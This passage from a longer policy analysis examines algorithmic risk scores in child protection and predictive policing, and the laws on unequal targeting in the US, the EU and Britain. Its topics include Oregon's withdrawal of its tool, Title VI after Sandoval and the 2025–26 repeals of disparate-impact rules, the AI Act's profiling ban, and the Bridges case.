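In May 2022, Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff by email that it would drop its hotline tool by the end of June. According to Ho and Burke (2022), *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, the department cited "extensive analysis" and a wish to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press reported on Allegheny's tool, and after Senator Ron Wyden asked the department about racial bias.

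The department gave a different reason in public: the state was moving to Structured Decision Making, a less automated screening method that uses information specific to each family, and the score did not fit into it. Its spokesman, Jake Sunderland, told Willamette Week for *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022) that biased results had not prompted the decision. He would not tell Ho and Burke about any disparities behind the change. Oregon's withdrawal is therefore only weak evidence that its fairness correction failed, and it provides no evidence that the correction worked.

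California spent $195,273 developing a model with Putnam-Hornstein's team. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the state stopped work after exploring how the tool might affect racial equity. NCCPR (2022), which opposes these models, cites reporting by *The Imprint* that the state also found the model was missing real threats to children's safety.

In New Zealand, Vaithianathan and colleagues proposed predicting which children would be confirmed as victims of maltreatment by the age of five. The government dropped the plan after documents showed that the head of the social development ministry had objected to experimenting on children, regardless of the model's accuracy: "These are children, not lab rats." Emily Keddell, a social work professor at Otago University, found that the tool would probably have flagged more Māori families for investigation. Vaithianathan replied that she had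 worked extensively with Māori researchers and that agencies should listen to critics and make their own decisions.

### Los Angeles carries on

Los Angeles County kept its tool, although it had the same developers as California and much of the same evidence. It had moved the score away from the decision to investigate, and its monitoring found no rise in confirmed maltreatment, new cases or removals among flagged Black children. An ethical review by Brett Drake and Melissa Jonson-Reid found no concerns "beyond those of prior practice". Drake attributes most of the racial gap in child protection to poverty.

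The county's figures on what happened to flagged families are reassuring, but its figures on who was flagged are less so. Black children make up 22 percent of the city's child population, but in the Lancaster office they were 59 percent of flagged children and 42 percent of the other children under investigation. Most of the gap between their shares of the population and of flagged children existed before the model ran, and the model widened it.

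Los Angeles County DCFS announced in September 2024 that the tool continued to show promise (*New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, 2024). In July 2025 the county gave the model a new use, called Enhanced Referral Review, and in April 2026 it expanded the criteria for selecting cases, according to the department's *Report Addendum No.1* (2026).

### The case for ending scores

Some critics think no repair to these tools is enough. Samant and colleagues describe a child-welfare system that treats bad housing, poor healthcare and low wages as parents' personal failings. On this view, a more accurate score would only help officials find poor families to correct, and the money spent on scoring would do more good if it paid for housing.

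Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, argue that the scores also predict badly. They studied families at an agency in the Midwest, using two common questionnaires that rate parents' attitudes and how well a family functions. Their best model based on the questionnaires was right 86.4 percent of the time about whether children would return to their parents. Its overall accuracy was high because most children did return, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which they did not. A model based on caseworkers' written notes identified 35.7 percent of these cases, still too few to rely on.

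This is good evidence against building models on those questionnaires. It is much weaker evidence about hotline tools, which use different data to predict a different outcome. The sample was also small, with between 133 and 221 families for each model that used questionnaires.

Defenders reply that officials who work without scores are also biased. Putnam-Hornstein argues that algorithms can guard against subjective judgement, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that Allegheny's screeners treated high-scoring Black and White families more alike once they had the tool. In policing, Semsar and colleagues found that ordinary hot spots methods also had feedback problems.

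That is a strong argument against returning the same decisions to unaided screeners and police sergeants. It does not address the concerns of people who want far fewer patrols and investigations, because they object to the contact itself, however officials choose whom to contact. Dropping a tool does not achieve that reduction either. In 2018, Oregon's screeners sent 51 percent of 85,974 reports for investigation, and replacing the score with another screening method would not by itself reduce that number.

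## The law on unequal targeting

Oregon's child-protection department and the Los Angeles police dropped their tools by choice. A court or regulator can force an agency to change only if its targeting breaks a law. That depends largely on whether the law prohibits unequal effects or only deliberate discrimination.

### Discrimination with and without intent

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race. A police chief would be doing this by telling a software company to raise the score of every mostly Black block, or by choosing a neutral-looking forecast in order to put more officers in Black areas. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intends it. A forecast built on skewed records could have a disparate impact even if the chief, the vendor and every officer wanted to treat people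 equally.

American agencies and courts have usually tested for disparate impact in three steps: whether a practice has an unequal effect, whether it is justified, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Eastgate and Westgate, the two invented areas with equal crime but unequal records, illustrate this test. The forecast gives mostly Black Eastgate 75 of every 100 patrol hours. If officers in both areas stop one innocent resident for every five hours of patrol, then in a week with 100 patrol hours they stop 15 innocent people in Eastgate and 5 in Westgate. If the stops match the racial makeup of each area, 14 of the 20 people stopped are Black and 6 are White, although the two areas together have equal numbers of Black and White residents.

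A resident who complained would first have to show this unequal effect and trace it to a particular practice, in this case the forecast. Showing extra patrol hours alone might not be enough, since many people want more patrols and the burden comes from the stops.

The department would then have to justify the forecast. Guidance from FHWA, the federal highway agency, called for a "substantial, legitimate justification". Preventing burglary is a legitimate aim, but the department would also need evidence that the forecast helps prevent it. Its records would help, because they show three times as many crimes in Eastgate. The resident could reply with a victim survey showing that the two areas have equal crime, but few cities have surveys that detailed. Without one, the department could probably justify the gap as a response to crime, even if it came from unequal recording.

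Even a justified forecast can fail the test if the department could feasibly use an alternative with a less unequal effect. Suppose its analysts remove from the data the incidents that officers discovered on patrol, and the forecast still predicts burglary just as well. Patrol hours now split 60 to 40, so innocent Black residents would account for about 12 of the 20 weekly stops instead of 14. The department would struggle to defend the original version. It would have a much better case for keeping the original if the new version missed a third of the burglaries.

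The ACLU and HRDAG audit in Allegheny produced this sort of evidence. It found inputs that the county could drop with almost no loss of accuracy. But dropping them would have narrowed the racial gap only slightly, so a county that lost on this step might not have to change much.

### Why constitutional claims need proof of intent

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection binds every police department and child-protection agency in the United States, but it prohibits only intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., had failed a written test at about four times the rate of White applicants. The Supreme Court held that the unequal result did not by itself violate the Constitution. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), it added that a policy violates the guarantee only if officials chose it because of its effect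 on a group, not if they merely knew about the effect. A police chief who keeps using a forecast because he thinks it prevents burglary therefore does not break this rule, even if he knows that the forecast burdens Black residents.

Plaintiffs can prove discriminatory intent indirectly, for example through the history of a decision or a departure from normal procedure. The *Floyd* ruling on stop-and-frisk relied partly on the police's use of racial descriptions from crime complaints. A forecast that uses only the type, place and time of each crime leaves much less evidence of that kind.

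The Constitution also restricts some remedies for these disparities. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, when a government treats people differently by race, even to help a disadvantaged group. Oregon's separate cut-offs for each racial group were explicit disparate treatment. The Indianapolis method, which adjusts forecasts using residents' race, would face the same objection. Removing old records from a model is legally safer because the same rule applies to everyone.

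### Title VI after Sandoval

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The law covers most police departments and state child-protection agencies. The statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, but federal agencies wrote regulations under it that also covered discriminatory effects. The Justice Department's version, from 1966, barred the agencies it funded from using "criteria or methods of administration which have the effect" of discriminating, which could include a forecast used to assign police patrols.

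In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a Spanish speaker challenged Alabama's policy of giving its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could sue over intentional discrimination under Title VI but could not sue to enforce the regulations on unequal effects. It assumed, without deciding, that those regulations were valid. After the ruling, Eastgate's residents could only complain to a federal agency, which could investigate, negotiate changes and ultimately threaten the department's funding.

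Federal agencies seldom used this power. In the preamble to its December 2025 rule, the Department of Justice (2025) calls its own enforcement of the disparate-impact regulations since *Sandoval* "minimal and sporadic". The department made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion over four years. From fiscal year 2020 to 2024, it had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of the recipients, and it did not track how many concerned only disparate impact.

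### What changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump moved against the disparate-impact regulations in April 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and revoked the presidential approvals behind the Justice Department's regulations. It directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Agencies also had to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the theory, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The order could not change Title VI, which only Congress can amend.

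On December 10, 2025, the Justice Department repealed its general ban on discriminatory effects. It also removed references to effects from its rule on where funded agencies put their facilities and deleted provisions on affirmative action and some employment practices. The changes took effect that day without a public comment period, under an exception for rules about grants.

The department argues that a regulation cannot forbid what the statute permits. It cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a statute has a single best meaning and that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of it. The department also argues that, in practice, agencies afraid of liability will start balancing outcomes by race, which equal protection forbids. That concern applies to Oregon's separate cut-offs, but less to the third step of the test, because an agency can often narrow a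 gap by choosing better data for everyone.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that the executive order misunderstands the law and pushes agencies to ask judges to lift court orders won on disparate-impact grounds. In response to the argument that unequal effects can expose subtle intentional discrimination, the Justice Department said that investigators can still use racial statistics as evidence of intent. Under the department's legal manual, they can also weigh all the evidence together instead of following the sequence a court would use. But this does little for people subject to a skewed forecast, because the statistics might show a large effect that nobody intended.

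The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed with the same change in June 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported another in July. The most important change for families is the July 2026 rule from HHS, the federal health department and main federal funder of child protection. Its civil rights director, Paula Stannard, said the department would not pressure state agencies "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, notes that HHS also acted without public comment.

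The main litigation comes from Louisiana and began before the order, in a dispute over environmental rules. In August 2024, a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department from enforcing their disparate-impact requirements against any entity in the state (Cain, 2024). His order named the same Justice Department provision that the 2025 rule later repealed, so it already protected Louisiana's police departments from such enforcement. The state then asked him to strike down the regulations themselves (EPA, 2025). Dickerson (2026) reported in September that a judge had struck down the EPA's regulations.

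A later administration could try to restore the regulations, but it would need staff and would have to persuade courts that *Loper Bright* allows them. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75 percent of its attorneys between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to the Human Rights Watch report *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026). That leaves far fewer people to investigate intentional discrimination, which is still illegal.

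State law can fill part of the gap. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, explain that the Justice Department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims under Title VI, but the repeal does not affect state statutes. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local governments to use methods that have discriminatory effects, and lets people sue. In 2013 an Illinois appeals court allowed residents to proceed with a suit over how Chicago deployed its police officers. The residents complained that Black and Latino neighbourhoods had too few officers and slower responses to emergency calls, but the same law could cover a forecast that led police to send too many.

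### The inquiry into Allegheny's tool

In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that lawyers from the Civil Rights Division were examining whether Allegheny's tool discriminated against disabled people or other protected groups. The concern about disability came from the tool's use of mental-health records.

Disabled parents' main protections, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, are separate from Title VI, so the December 2025 rule does not settle the Allegheny question. The April 2025 order could still affect it, since agencies had to review any pending investigation that relied on disparate impact. The Justice Department has announced no finding against the county and no settlement with it. The lack of an announcement does not mean the county has been cleared, and other counties still have no guidance from the case on whether they may use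 mental-health records in a score.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union regulates some predictions directly, without requiring proof of a racial gap. Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans AI systems that use only profiling or a person's personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict their risk of committing a crime. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. Examples of these characteristics in the Act's preamble include nationality, place of residence, number of children, debts and type of car.

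The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Police could use software to sort evidence about a burglary suspect whose fingerprints were on the window, but not to predict who will commit burglary based on people's debts and addresses.

The ban's reach depends largely on how courts read the word "solely". A force might argue that its list is legal because it also reflects an officer's judgement or a record of real offences. If courts decide that a brief human check is enough, the ban will prohibit very little. A list like Chicago's would be a hard case, because it combined arrests for violence with a person's age and history as a victim.

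Place-based forecasts generally fall outside the ban because they score locations, but the European Commission said in its February 2025 guidelines that the ban can still apply if police use an area's score to assess a person. Police would be allowed to send a car to a marked block, but they might not be allowed to raise a man's predicted chance of offending because he lives there. The racial gap in patrols that Lum and Isaac simulated in Oakland would therefore be lawful under this article, however large.

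Person-based tools that fall outside the ban can count as high-risk. If they do, their developers must check the training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before using them. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name patrol forecasts or child-abuse hotline scores. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing, and both the European Parliament and member governments backed that date in later negotiations.

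### Equality duties in Britain

British law still lets people sue over unequal effects. Under the Equality Act 2010, indirect discrimination occurs when an organisation applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people of one race at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. If Eastgate were in England, a Black resident whom officers had stopped could bring this claim. The force would have to justify the forecast, and its case for proportionality would be weaker if a less harmful alternative worked as well.

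The public sector equality duty also requires public bodies to have due regard, before anyone sues, to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

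The Court of Appeal found that the force had breached the duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The court accepted that there might be commercial reasons for this, but held that they did not excuse the force from making its own checks. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and there was no clear evidence that it was.

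The duty applies to crime prediction as well as facial recognition. A British force that buys a forecast and relies on the vendor's assurances would be in much the same position as South Wales Police. *Bridges* is therefore more useful than an indirect discrimination claim to someone who has no figures on who was stopped. Its weakness is that the duty covers only how a force makes a decision, so a force could measure a racial gap in its forecasts, consider it properly and still use them.

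### People who do not know they have a score

All these claims depend on someone finding out about the prediction. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that defendants alleging racially selective prosecution must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people of another race before a court will order the government to disclose its files. Some appeals courts have set a lower standard for claims about police. Even so, if officers stopped a driver on a Border Patrol tip but told him that his number plate was obstructed, he would have no reason to ask for the files.

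Public records laws help, but they work slowly. In June 2016, the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, asked the New York police for documents on their forecasting. It had to sue, and a judge ordered the release of some of the documents in December 2017. In Britain, a challenge based on the equality duty normally has to start within three months of the decision, and that deadline may pass long before residents hear of the decision.

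New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and since 2020 its police have had to publish policies on the surveillance technology they use. Researchers and lawyers can learn from these disclosures that a tool exists, but a mother cannot learn from them that the city's child-protection model selected her case. Parents in Allegheny County have a similar problem. Lauren and Andrew Hackney, whose baby daughter the county took into foster care, told the Associated Press that they suspected their disabilities had affected the county tool's score, but they could not find out the score.

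Some places have gone beyond disclosure. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was based, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the city council finds that a particular system would protect civil rights. In 2025, Montana restricted how state and local governments use AI to classify people and required human review of some decisions. Utah and California passed laws that year requiring police officers to disclose when they have used AI to write reports, but this does not help someone whom a forecast brought to an officer's attention. Texas also passed a law in 2025, which prohibits AI systems intended to discriminate but specifies that a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent.

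The EU's rules on high-risk AI include a public register, but police entries go in a section that the public cannot see. In Britain, central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, while police forces are only encouraged to. Neither system guarantees that people on a police list will find out they are on it.
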